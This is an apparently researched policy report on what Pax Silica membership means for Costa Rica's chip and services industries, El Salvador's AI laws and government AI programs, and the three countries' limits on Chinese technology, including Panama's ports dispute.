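In 2014 Intel decided to move assembly and testing to Asia and laid off 1,500 workers. It kept a shared service center, which does office work for the rest of the company, and added research and development. The OECD's sales figures show how much each activity was worth:

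| Intel Costa Rica's sales | 2013 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly and testing | $993 million | None |
| Shared services | $115 million | $115 million |
| Research and development | None | $89 million |
| Total | $1,108 million | $204 million |

The new engineering work replaced about 9% of the lost sales. This is a useful precedent because Intel is again moving its production lines out of Costa Rica while keeping its engineers there.

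Intel came back during the pandemic, when chip shortages and tension with China made a plant near the United States more attractive. It began exporting tested chips in April 2020 and was running the whole assembly and testing process by September 2021. *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* (Naranjo, 2025) puts Intel's investment between 2020 and 2023 at about $1.5 billion. In September 2023 Intel said it would invest another $1.2 billion over two years. Intel's *Costa Rica Community Impact Report* (2024) counted more than 3,560 direct employees and about 4,200 contingent workers.

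The second departure came less than two years after that promise. On July 24, 2025, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company would consolidate its Costa Rican assembly and test operations into larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. In the letter, *Steps in the Right Direction*, Tan (2025) blamed earlier management for investing "too much, too soon", which had left Intel with scattered and underused factories. He also cancelled planned projects in Germany and Poland.

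Tan also wrote that Costa Rica remained a large and important site with key engineering teams and corporate functions. Press reports at the time said more than 2,000 employees would stay. The engineers work on design and on validation, which means running early versions of a chip to find faults before mass production.

Q Costa Rica's *Intel announces departure from Costa Rica* reports that Qorvo, an American maker of radio chips, announced around the same time that it would close its plant after 29 years. Intel and Qorvo were the only companies in the OECD's survey that assembled and tested chips in the country.

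Nothing since then suggests that Intel has reversed its decision. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025, but two months later the head of Intel's Vietnamese subsidiary confirmed the move, according to The Hanoi Times' *Intel expands Vietnam operations as it relocates chip assembly from Costa Rica*. In May 2026, Vietnam Investment Review's *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City* reported that Intel was transferring part of its Costa Rican work on chips for data-center servers and networks. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Intel still assembles or tests any chips in Costa Rica.

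Costa Rica's most direct contribution to AI supply chains was being moved to Asia seven weeks before the country joined Pax Silica. The US government may not mind much, because Vietnam is also on the State Department's list of priority economies for the cargo verification system, and moving work there does not increase dependence on China. But the move does not advance the goal of having more capacity in the Americas.

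### What remains of the chip industry

About 5,000 people worked for companies directly involved in Costa Rica's chip industry in 2022, by the OECD's count. This is what the main companies do, allowing for the departures:

| Activity | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Chip design, validation and related research | Intel, HPE, Altanova, Rydev, Grupo Capris |
| Design software | Siemens |
| Equipment and support for chip plants | Teradyne, Briskheat, Applied Materials |
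| Circuit boards and components | Samtec, East West, Smiths Group, Zollner, Bourns |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Intel and Qorvo, both leaving |

Applied Materials, one of the world's largest makers of chip production equipment, is the best recent addition to Costa Rica's chip industry. It set up a services center there in 2025, though such a center supports factories in other countries and is not a substitute for a factory in Costa Rica.

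The remaining companies give Costa Rica a better starting point than Panama. A new packaging plant could hire former Intel technicians and buy from suppliers that know the industry. This advantage will fade as former Intel workers find other jobs. Many could go into medical device manufacturing, which has grown about fivefold over twelve years while the electronics sector's value added rose only 9%.

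### The chip strategy and the CHIPS Act partnership

The US partnership with Costa Rica began in July 2023, two and a half years before Pax Silica. The State Department paid for it from the same ITSI fund as Panama's partnership. Silicon Semiconductor reports that the work in Costa Rica was to start with a review of the existing industry, regulations, workforce and infrastructure, which would guide further cooperation. In August 2023, President Biden and President Rodrigo Chaves endorsed the partnership at the White House.

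The OECD's study of the industry, begun in 2023 and revised through 2025, is probably that review. One of its main findings is that Costa Rica depends too heavily on a few companies. Intel's decision confirmed this before the OECD finished the study.

Costa Rica published its own strategy, the Semiconductor Roadmap, in March 2024, along with a decree that declared the industry to be of national interest. COMEX, the foreign trade ministry, coordinates it. OECD's *Understanding the policy and regulatory landscape* describes four parts:

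- **Workforce:** more technical training, English teaching and research.
- **Incentives:** new or updated benefits for foreign investors and for research.
- **Investment:** a targeted search for chip companies that might come.
- **Regulation:** faster permits and immigration procedures, and better protection of intellectual property.

The clearest results so far are in training and planning. COMEX surveyed chip companies about the skills they need and formed a working group with them and 12 academic institutions. Costa Rican and US companies committed more than $47 million in equipment, software and courses for training centers, according to CSIS. One center, at Universidad Latina in San José, designed its programs with ten multinationals and awards a certificate in assembly, testing and packaging. Its graduates may now struggle to find a local plant where they can use that training.

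The partnership is harder to credit with new factories. Intel began its big reinvestment in 2020, before the CHIPS Act, and reversed its later expansion while the partnership was still new. The OECD also suggests adding worker representatives and civil society to the working groups. That might improve the training plans, but it would not have affected Intel's decision about its worldwide network of factories.

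### Technology services and the free zones

Costa Rica is strong in the "digital services" included in Helberg's reported description. According to *Costa Rica y Guatemala como modelos regionales* (Urías, 2026), the UN's economic commission for the region, CEPAL, calls the country Central America's most advanced example of knowledge-based services and foreign investment.

In a shared service center, employees in one country handle accounting, purchasing, software support or cybersecurity for a multinational's offices elsewhere. Costa Rica suits this work because many of its graduates speak English and its working day overlaps with the US working day. The country exported roughly $16 billion of services in 2024, about a third of it tourism. Shared service centers fall under several headings in trade statistics and cybersecurity has no heading of its own, so their exact shares of these exports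 are hard to establish.

The services total also includes some factory work. The OECD notes that Costa Rica records most of its chip exports as processing services. If Intel sent silicon worth $1,000 to its Costa Rican plant and the plant did $50 of work on it, the country would record a services export of $50. Naranjo reports that these exports averaged $114 million a year before Intel's return and $750 million a year in the two years after its reinvestment. Losing them will therefore make Costa Rica's services exports look weaker even if software companies and service centers are doing well.

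Free zones are the government's main tool for attracting factories and service centers. PROCOMER, the state trade and investment promotion agency, runs the program. A qualifying service company generally pays no income tax for eight years and half the normal rate for the next four. It can also import equipment duty-free.

For a center that makes a taxable profit of $5 million a year, the normal 30% tax would be $1.5 million. The exemption would save it $12 million over the first eight years and another $3 million over the following four. (Companies outside the San José area get longer exemptions.)

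The offer has become less certain since many countries agreed on a 15% global minimum tax for large multinationals. COMEX's *Costa Rica Semiconductor Roadmap* (2024) also refers to this tax. If Costa Rica taxes such a company at zero, another country may collect the difference. A January 2026 agreement exempted US-based groups from most of these extra taxes, which helps Costa Rica because most of its big investors are American. CEPAL still advises Central American governments to attract investors with more than tax breaks.

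Free-zone companies of all kinds directly employ roughly 200,000 people. In 2024 Costa Rica won 73 new foreign investment projects, with more than 5,500 net jobs, according to Q Costa Rica's *AI a la Tica* (2025). Losing about 1,500 jobs at Intel would offset more than a quarter of those net jobs.

### AI and the demand for services

AI could weaken the basic reason for putting office work in Costa Rica. Suppose a company employs 100 people there to process invoices, and each costs $25,000 a year less than someone in Texas. The company saves $2.5 million a year. If AI software lets 30 people do the same work, 70 jobs disappear and the saving falls to $750,000. The company might then decide that a foreign office is no longer worth the trouble.

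So far the visible evidence is mostly the opening of new service centers. Newmont, a US mining company, opened one in August 2026 and promised 400 jobs. *Empresa minera abre centro de servicios en Costa Rica* (Villalobos, 2026) reports that it will support operations in eight countries that produce gold, copper and zinc. This is a small example of how Costa Rican office workers can contribute to a mineral supply chain without a mine or a port.

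In November, Solix Technologies opened a center in Curridabat, near San José, for international projects in AI, data management and archiving. It expects up to 30 jobs in 2027, according to Ramírez's *Multinacional abre centro de servicios de IA y proyecta 30 empleos* (2026).

These openings show that demand has not collapsed, but they are poor evidence of the overall trend, because companies tend to announce new offices and rarely announce that they have stopped replacing people who leave. Sector-wide hiring figures, broken down by type of work, would be much more informative.

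### Engineers, electricity, ports and wages

The main obstacle to another packaging plant may be scale, which Costa Rica can do little about. Suppose a company's testing equipment costs $100 million a year regardless of use and can test 10 million chips a year. Testing then costs $10 a chip at full capacity and $20 at half capacity. A company with two half-empty plants can save a lot by closing one, and it will usually keep the larger. Intel's largest assembly and test site is in Ho Chi Minh City and has more than 2,700 direct employees.

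Engineering talent is one of Costa Rica's relative strengths. CSIS counts over 11,000 professional and technical graduates a year with relevant skills, in a country of about 5 million people. But these graduates come from many fields, and chip companies compete for them with service centers and medical device makers. Medical and precision equipment made up 46% of goods exports in the first seven months of 2026.

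Costa Rica's higher wages are a disadvantage against Vietnam. The minimum wage for unskilled workers is around $700 a month in Costa Rica and $200 in Ho Chi Minh City. Intel pays well above the minimum in both places, but the gap is still likely to be large. The colón's rise against the dollar has made the disadvantage worse. A salary of one million colones a month costs a foreign company about $1,430 at 700 colones to the dollar, close to the rate in mid-2022, and $2,000 at 500, a typical rate in 2025.

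About 98% of Costa Rica's electricity comes from renewable sources, but prices are considerably higher than in the United States, according to CSIS. Most of the electricity is hydropower, so droughts are a risk. In May 2024 the state utility announced rationing, then called it off when rain arrived.

A proposed data center would put far more strain on the grid than a packaging plant. La República's *Limón albergaría primer data center para inteligencia artificial del país* (2026) reports that a company called Quantum wants to build the country's first AI data center on 42 hectares in Limón, on the Caribbean coast, and that it could eventually need 200 megawatts. That is about a tenth of Costa Rica's peak demand. At roughly 13 kilowatts for each AI server, including cooling, 200 megawatts could run about 15,000 servers. At $300,000 each, the servers would cost more than $4 billion, so the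 project probably depends on finding a very large customer.

Limón has a container port less than 1,500 nautical miles from Houston, which would help with shipping heavy equipment for such a project. Ports matter less for finished chips, which usually travel by air. Poor roads and other infrastructure are a more general problem, which the US Department of Commerce was still raising in 2024, according to CSIS.

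### What has followed from joining Pax Silica

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly tied an investment or grant in Costa Rica to Pax Silica. Membership gives Costa Rica access to the planned Foundry School training program, if the State Department opens it as announced. The department could still choose Costa Rica for Phase 2 of the Panama pilot.

Several other developments came after the signing but do not appear to be results of it. The Newmont and Solix centers are private investments of a kind that Costa Rica has attracted for decades. Quantum's data center is still a proposal, and there is no evidence that the State Department is involved.

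The government has also kept looking for chip companies. In October 2026, PROCOMER promoted Costa Rica to investors at SEMICON West, a large industry fair in San Francisco (PROCOMER, 2026). COMEX and PROCOMER had sent a delegation to the same fair a year earlier, in Phoenix (PR Newswire, *Costa Rica Showcased Its Strength at the World's Leading Semiconductor Industry Fair*, 2025). Membership therefore did not start the effort, though it may have given them something new to tell investors.

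Skill Forward, a training program launched in November, looks more like a Pax Silica project because it covers both chips and corporate services. But The Costa Rica News' *Private Initiative to Train High-Tech and Semiconductor Talent in Costa Rica* (2026) describes it as private, and its purpose is to match short, specialized courses to local employers' needs.

Official contacts don't provide clearer evidence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited Costa Rica in February 2025, and the US Embassy then promoted moving key supply chains to the hemisphere, but this was ten months before Pax Silica existed.

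Five months is too short for a new factory, but a letter of intent or a funded study could have appeared by now. Neither has, which is weak evidence that membership has not yet changed investors' plans.

### The arguments at home

Foreign minister Manuel Tovar, who led the negotiations, said membership brings Costa Rica closer to its strategic partner and creates opportunities for investment and economic security, Murillo reports. Paula Bogantes, the science and technology minister, called it international recognition of decades of work on innovation and skills. Both ministers had pursued much the same goal under the Biden administration, when they and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo discussed moving chip production closer to the United States.

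The best argument for joining is that it required little of Costa Rica. The Declaration isn't binding, and the country had already restricted Chinese suppliers of 5G equipment in 2023. If even one chip-packaging company considers Costa Rica because of its membership, joining will probably have been worth the effort.

Domestic critics have focused less on Pax Silica than on problems at home that they see as neglected. After Intel's announcement in 2025, business chambers complained that the government was slow to make decisions important to investors. They wanted more flexible working hours, changes to the electricity system, simpler paperwork and help for exporters with the exchange rate. Some of these demands are contentious. Longer shifts, for example, would suit factories that run around the clock, but many workers oppose them. Still, the chambers are right that signing a declaration does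 not lower electricity prices or speed up permits.

Costa Rica's reliance on the United States is another concern. Ratzlaff and Fiocchetto (2026) report in *Gallo pinto con frijoles rojos* that the United States bought 47% of Costa Rica's exports in both 2024 and 2025. They think Costa Rica's government has managed the relationship well, but warn that an administration's favor ends when it leaves office. They recommend building ties with American states and cities too, starting with New Orleans and southern Louisiana. In August 2025, the Trump administration put a 15% tariff on most Costa Rican goods despite the two governments' good relations.

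## El Salvador's offer of digital services

El Salvador offers technology companies long tax exemptions, some protection from lawsuits over AI, and a government willing to try their products nationwide. That makes it an attractive place to test and sell AI, but there is little evidence that it supplies many digital services to other countries. In its best-known AI projects, El Salvador is the customer and American companies provide the technology.

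### Fifteen years without income tax

The tax exemptions come from the *Ley de Fomento a la Innovación y Manufactura de Tecnologías*, which the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador passed in April 2023. The law covers software, cloud computing, AI and cybersecurity, along with chip manufacturing and assembly. A company that makes a new investment in one of these fields can apply to the economy ministry for a "total exemption" from income tax on that activity for 15 years. It also pays no capital gains tax, no municipal tax on its net assets and no import taxes on the equipment it needs.

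A company with a taxable profit of $5 million a year would save $22.5 million over 15 years from the exemption, based on the normal 30% rate, compared with $15 million in a free zone near San José. Yet Costa Rica has a much larger service industry, so tax is probably not what limits El Salvador's.

A company that claims the exemption must spend at least 5% of its operating budget on research, development and innovation, and it can't combine the exemption with free-zone benefits. If it gives the ministry false information, it must pay any unpaid tax plus a fine of at most 20 monthly minimum wages, or roughly $8,000. Repeat offenders lose the exemption, which is a much stronger deterrent.

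The ministry must also evaluate whether the exemptions work. The law took effect around June 2023 and gives the ministry three and a half years to publish the results, so they are due at about the end of 2026. The results could show how many technology companies the law has attracted. Companies that already have an exemption would keep it even if the legislature made the terms less generous.

### What the AI law protects

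In February 2025 the legislature passed the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), which created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, known as ANIA. Companies that join ANIA's register and follow the technical rules for their field get several legal protections. Suppose a US company develops a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms:

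| What happens | Company's position under the AI law |
| --- | --- |
| The chatbot makes mistakes in a sandbox, an isolated test environment | No liability, unless the company has deployed it commercially or the test directly interferes with users' rights |
| A criminal uses it to pose as a doctor | No liability if the company shows "reasonable efforts" to meet security, ethical and operating standards |
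| Someone abroad uses an exported version and comes to harm | No liability if the company followed Salvadoran export law and relevant international agreements |
| It gives a Salvadoran patient bad advice in normal use | No specific protection |

The last row covers the case that would probably worry a medical company most. The export protection is also weaker than it looks, because a Texas court would not have to follow Salvadoran law if a Texan patient sued. A company selling AI services from El Salvador would still be subject to the rules of its customers' countries.

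The law is fairly strict about decisions involving AI. Anyone who uses AI commercially, or to decide who gets a right or service, must tell people whether AI made or drove the decision, explain the decision, and let people appeal to a human who can reverse it. No general US federal law requires this. But El Salvador's law contains no fines, and ANIA's main power over violators is to report them to their regulators, "if there are any". A company without a regulator mainly risks losing its legal protections.

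The law also bars private companies from unduly restricting the reuse or improvement of AI outputs unless Salvadoran law expressly allows the restriction. This might worry the AI companies that El Salvador wants to attract, because many AI developers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and it is unclear whether a Salvadoran court would enforce such a ban. The law protects intellectual property and proprietary algorithms, though, which would help a developer's case.

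The Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) published its operating rules, *Resolución No. 0001/2025*, on August 25, 2025, more than five months after the law took effect. The rules apply to companies based in El Salvador and to foreign companies' local branches, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología*. García & Bodán's *El Salvador promotes robotic technologies for commercial, public and healthcare use* describes a July 2025 law on commercial and public uses of robots, which ANIA also administers.

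### AI in government, clinics and schools

El Salvador's main AI programs all depend on foreign technology or money:

| Program | Foreign partners | Money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital government services | Google | Reportedly about $500 million over seven years | Agreement signed in 2023; Google office opened in 2024 |
| DoctorSV, a telehealth app | Google and CAF, a regional development bank | A loan | Running since 2025; second phase announced in April 2026 |
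| Grok in public schools | xAI | No sum announced | Rollout planned through late 2027; number of schools reached unclear |

DoctorSV is the most developed of these. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) describes how its second phase is meant to work. A patient answers a questionnaire, and an AI assistant combines the answers with medical records to look for signs of chronic disease. It then orders laboratory tests without an in-person appointment. When the results come back, the assistant suggests a diagnostic category to a doctor, who sees the patient through the app. The assistant also sends reminders and schedules calls to help patients continue their treatment.

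Rafael Aguirre of the doctors' union SIMETRISSS argues that chronic illness requires direct monitoring and that remote appointments can delay the discovery of complications. Iván Solano, president of the country's Medical College, accepts that the app may help some patients now but opposes giving it priority for money and supplies. The government reportedly dismissed more than 7,700 public health workers in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the app adds to ordinary care or replaces it.

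An article in the medical journal *The Lancet* called the program a "replicable model" for countries with limited resources. The program could help other countries, but they could copy it without buying anything from El Salvador. Much of the revenue from a foreign version might go to Google or another cloud company.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. At a steady pace, the rollout would have reached about 2,500 schools by now. Graterol reports in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”* that a government AI initiative began in 171 schools, but it isn't clear whether this is the Grok program. If it is, it started in about 3% of the promised schools.

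The World Bank (2026) approved a separate program in March to improve learning and the use of technology in grades 2 to 11. This type of program pays out as the government achieves agreed results, so it should eventually give better evidence of what was delivered than a company's announcement does.

The most recent news about Google came in July, two weeks after the Pax Silica summit. Diario La Página's *El Salvador y Google establecen acuerdo para continuar desarrollo de la IA* (2026) refers to an agreement in its headline, but its summary describes only a meeting at which Vice President Félix Ulloa and Google's representatives discussed AI development.

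President Nayib Bukele called his country a "testbed for innovation" when he announced the xAI partnership, and that phrase may best describe what El Salvador supplies. Few governments would let a company try its product across a national school system. xAI expects the work to produce new teaching methods and datasets that it could use elsewhere. El Salvador's benefit from these depends partly on who owns the data, which xAI has not announced.

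### Capacity to serve other countries

El Salvador's capacity to sell digital services abroad is modest. Current figures are patchy, so the following are approximate levels for the mid-2020s:

| Measure | Approximate level | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak electricity demand | 1,200 megawatts | A 100-megawatt data center would add about 8% |
| Business electricity price | 15 to 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour | About twice the US industrial average |
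| Internet users | 70% of the population | Access is lower in rural areas |
| Call center and outsourcing jobs | 30,000 | Out of a population of about 6 million |
| Services exports | $5 billion to $6 billion a year | About a third of Costa Rica's, with tourism the largest part |

No reliable public figure exists for the total computing power of Salvadoran data centers. The country has a few commercial facilities, which mostly serve local businesses, and Google's nearest large cloud region is in Mexico. The network company IFX plans to spend $6 million in El Salvador, enough to buy only about 20 AI servers.

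Expensive electricity is a disadvantage but may not be decisive. An AI server running at 13 kilowatts uses about 114,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $19,400 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and $9,700 at 8.5 cents. The difference is small compared with the price of the server, and the tax exemption could make up for it if the data center were profitable. Finding customers who need their servers to be in El Salvador is a harder problem.

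The electricity supply is better than the price suggests. A 378-megawatt gas plant opened in 2022, and geothermal plants provide a steady share of the country's electricity even in a drought. International internet connections are weaker. El Salvador has no Caribbean coast, and its internet traffic has long travelled overland through neighboring countries to reach submarine cables. This matters little for a call center but more for a company selling cloud services to customers in several countries.

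Call centers are El Salvador's most established digital export. Many of their workers learned English while living in the United States. AI threatens this work, as it does Costa Rica's office jobs, and could shrink it before new AI companies make up for the loss. Existing call centers also can't claim the 15-year exemption, because it covers only new investments.

Chip design or AI engineering would need more specialists than El Salvador now has. Government projects can train some of them, particularly if Salvadoran engineers build and maintain the systems. If Google and xAI do most of that work abroad, Salvadoran staff will mainly learn to use the products.

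### The dispute over light regulation

The AI law fits the pro-growth approach of the AI Opportunity Statement, which El Salvador probably signed. The law imposes mandatory risk requirements only on systems that handle confidential, restricted or personal data, and it bars restrictions on lawful uses of open-source AI. But El Salvador passed the law 16 months before the Statement, so it was not a concession to Pax Silica.

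Making the government's case in April 2026, Stacy Herbert of the Bitcoin Office called El Salvador "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasted it with countries that build "regulatory walls" around AI. Investors get clear legal protections, and the government can act quickly because Bukele's party holds 54 of the legislature's 60 seats. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country's laws did well in a UNESCO assessment. UNESCO carried out the assessment with ANIA, so it is not fully independent.

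In September 2026, El Salvador passed a law to speed up national AI and robotics projects. Alegria (2026) reports in *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* that the law allows direct contracting for these projects under certain conditions. ANIA decides which projects qualify, and they can include data centers and work already in progress. A government agency might hire a data center company without first inviting competing bids. That could save months, but it would make an inflated price harder to detect.

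ANIA's position makes this riskier. The president appoints its director and can remove them for listed reasons, including serious breaches of duty. The agency both promotes and supervises AI. It can charge for services and accept private donations, and the law does not expressly stop it from taking money from companies it oversees, though state auditors check its budget. According to Periódico Equilibrium's *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the director resigned shortly after the June summit. This was less than three months before ANIA gained its new role in contracting.

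Weak courts undermine the promise of legal certainty. In May 2021, Bukele's allies in the legislature dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, along with the attorney general. An investor who fell out with the government might struggle to defend a tax exemption, even if the law clearly protects it. Policy can also change quickly. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, then made its use voluntary in 2025 under pressure from the International Monetary Fund.

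Personal data is the other main concern. El Salvador passed data protection and cybersecurity laws in November 2024. The International Trade Administration's *El Salvador Country Commercial Guide* describes them as significant progress, and the AI law leaves both in force. But cybersecurity experts cited by Global Voices say there is too little information to know whether DoctorSV will protect medical records. In 2021, people reported that their identities had been used without permission in Chivo, the government's Bitcoin wallet, and hackers broke into government systems several times in 2024.

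The government's critics also fear deliberate misuse. In 2022, researchers at Citizen Lab and Access Now found that someone had used Pegasus spyware against 35 Salvadoran journalists and activists. The government denied responsibility, and the researchers could not prove who had done it. Even so, a foreign hospital or bank would have good reason to ask who could see its customers' records before storing them in El Salvador.

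The government's argument is strongest for companies that want to test low-risk software quickly and can leave if conditions change. It is much less convincing for a data center that needs 15 years of stable rules or a service that handles foreign patients' data.

### The US trade agreement and Pax Silica projects

El Salvador and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in January 2026. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called it the first of its kind in the Western Hemisphere, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the U.S.–El Salvador Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In a framework the two governments published in November 2025, El Salvador agreed to avoid digital trade barriers such as discriminatory taxes on digital services. This commitment mainly helps American companies sell to Salvadorans. It is unclear whether the January agreement has taken effect.

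Most Salvadoran goods have faced an additional 10% US tariff since July 24, 2026, according to Chambers' *El Salvador Maintains Preferential Treatment Under New U.S. Tariffs*. Call centers and software companies don't pay it because it applies only to goods. That gives the government another reason to promote digital exports, though the advantage doesn't depend on membership in Pax Silica.

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have publicly credited any project or funding in El Salvador to Pax Silica. The Google agreement, DoctorSV and the Grok program all began before the country joined, and El Salvador can't host Phase 2 of the Panama pilot under the current terms.

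## What the three are asked to do about Chinese companies and technology

Washington wants Pax Silica members to rely less on Chinese technology. But most of the firm limits on Chinese companies in Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador were in place before those countries joined. The clearest new demand, to stay out of a Chinese-led AI organization, is in a draft letter that the State Department may never have sent.

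| Limit | Source | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Huawei equipment in Costa Rica's 5G networks | Costa Rican decree, August 2023 | Binding |
| Panama leaves the Belt and Road Initiative | Panamanian government, February 2025 | Formal decision |
| CK Hutchison loses two Panamanian ports | Panama's Supreme Court, January 2026 | Binding |
| No US award money for Huawei or ZTE equipment | US grant rules, since 2020 | Binding on whoever builds the Panama pilot |
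| Trusted networks, cooperation on investment screening | Pax Silica Declaration, signed June 2026 | Not binding |
| No membership in China's AI organization | Draft State Department letter, August 2026 | A request, apparently unsent |
| Fewer Chinese AI models | US diplomatic warnings | Expected at most |

### How "trusted" becomes a limit

The Declaration doesn't define a trusted supplier or name any company, so any limit on Huawei has to come from elsewhere. A government can pass its own rule, as Costa Rica did, or the United States can attach conditions to its funding.

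The Panama pilot shows how the second method works. If Panamanian customs needs new network equipment to connect to the cargo platform, US grant rules bar the American builder from using the award to buy Huawei or ZTE products, but the rules don't apply if Panama pays with its own money. The State Department could still object to connecting the platform to Chinese equipment, but it has published no such condition.

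Washington also uses informal pressure. In September 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on Central Americans who work with the Chinese Communist Party to undermine the rule of law. A month later, President Mulino complained that someone at the US Embassy was threatening to revoke Panamanians' visas over ties to China. In early 2025 the United States had revoked the visas of several Costa Rican legislators, including some who had criticized the 5G decree. It then revoked the visa of former president Óscar Arias, who had established relations with Beijing in 2007. The threat of losing a visa probably deters an official with family or business in Miami more than anything in the Declaration does.

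Investment screening is the commitment most likely to require new laws, because none of the three countries appears to have a general system for reviewing foreign investors on security grounds. If the US government presses them on the Declaration, it may well start with investment screening.

### The draft letter

On August 14, 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, which probably include all three countries. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the letter would warn countries that they will lose their place in the US-led coalition if they also join Beijing's. The draft does not name China, but it urges governments to "choose deliberately" and rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

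In the draft, the department also calls signing the Declaration "a commitment", a much stronger reading than its text supports. The Declaration has no rule against joining other groups and no procedure for expelling anyone. In practice, Washington could exclude a country by no longer inviting it to meetings or considering it for projects. Panama would have the most to lose, because it is the only one of the three with a planned project.

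Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, also reported that the letter had not gone out and was not a binding decision. As of early December, there is no public sign that the department has sent it.

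None of the three governments appears to have responded publicly, which is unsurprising if none received a letter. The draft did get some attention in Panama, where *Pax Silica vs WAICO* (de La Espriella, 2026), in the newspaper La Prensa, presented the rivalry as a cold war over AI. The Chinese reaction came mainly through state media. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quoted Chinese observers who called the demand coercive and predicted that it would divide supply chains. The article appeared in Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party, so it is better evidence of Beijing's position than of the likely effects.

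Kazakhstan is the best test of the threat because it was the only country known to have joined both groups when Reuters saw the draft. Washington does not seem to have removed Kazakhstan, since the number of signatories did not fall between August and October.

### China's rival organization

The Chinese-led group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, three weeks after the Pax Silica summit. Xinhua's *Firman 29 países acuerdo sobre establecimiento de Organización Mundial de Cooperación* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, meant to promote international cooperation on AI and make the technology beneficial, safe and fair.

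IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* treats WAICO as an apparent response to Pax Silica. The timing only partly fits, because Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. Pax Silica is mainly about minerals, chips and logistics, while WAICO concentrates on AI itself, including open-source models and help for poorer countries, so a government could want to join both. That is presumably why the State Department drafted the letter.

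WAICO is the more formal of the two because its members sign and then ratify an agreement. China's legislature ratified it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first member to do so. Many of the other signatories may therefore still need time to become full members.

Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador do not appear to belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) names Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela as founders from Latin America. Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, of which only Dominica is in the Americas. That makes 37, but 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at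 38 in November, so at least one remains unidentified. It is unlikely to be one of these three, because a second Pax Silica member joining WAICO would have been big news.

There is no public record of China inviting any of the three individually. But the spokesman said China welcomes more countries, so they could probably join.

The three countries lose little so far by staying out of China's AI governing body. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or 1,000 a year, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if China gave these places only to the body's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

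The State Department has not applied the draft's logic to its own cargo project. Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement by July 31, but all three were still on the list of priority economies when the department reissued its call for proposals on August 14, the day the draft leaked. The department may not have revised the list, but as written, it allows Vietnam to host Phase 2 of the Panama pilot and excludes El Salvador.

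### Panama: Belt and Road and the ports

Panama switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in 2017 and became the first Latin American country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program for building and financing infrastructure abroad. Secretary of State Rubio visited in February 2025, while President Trump was threatening to take back the canal. Within days, Mulino announced that Panama had given Beijing notice of its withdrawal from the initiative, which made it the first Latin American country to leave. He said the decision was his own, but the timing strongly suggests that US pressure played a part.

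Leaving the Belt and Road Initiative cost Panama little directly, because its agreement guaranteed no money. The most ambitious Chinese proposal, a railway of about $4 billion from Panama City towards the Costa Rican border, had never gone ahead. Panama also did not expel Chinese builders, and a Chinese consortium kept its contract, originally worth about $1.4 billion, for a fourth bridge over the canal.

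The ports dispute had larger consequences. CK Hutchison, a private conglomerate based in Hong Kong, had run the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal since 1997 through a subsidiary, Panama Ports Company. In 2021 Panama's maritime authority extended the concession by 25 years. The company loaded and unloaded ships at the two ends of the canal but did not operate the canal itself, despite Trump's claims that China did.

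In March 2025 CK Hutchison agreed in principle to sell its stake, along with dozens of ports elsewhere, to a group led by the American investor BlackRock and the shipping company MSC. The deal valued all the ports at about $23 billion. Beijing objected, and the sale stalled. Meanwhile Panama's comptroller audited the concession, said the state had lost large sums under it, and took the case to the Supreme Court. In late January 2026 the court ruled the concession unconstitutional.

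Panama took over the two terminals on February 23 and gave them to temporary operators for up to 18 months. It will therefore need a longer-term arrangement by about August 2027. No mainland Chinese or Hong Kong company now runs any of the five main terminals:

| Terminal | Operator | Home of parent company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balboa | APM Terminals, part of Maersk (temporary) | Denmark |
| Cristóbal | Terminal Investment Limited, part of MSC (temporary) | Switzerland |
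| Manzanillo | SSA Marine and partners | United States |
| Colón Container Terminal | Evergreen | Taiwan |
| PSA Panama | PSA International | Singapore |

This helps the cargo verification system, because operators from these places are less likely to refuse to share data with a US-funded platform. But it was not a condition of joining Pax Silica. The comptroller brought the case in 2025, and the court ruled five months before Panama signed.

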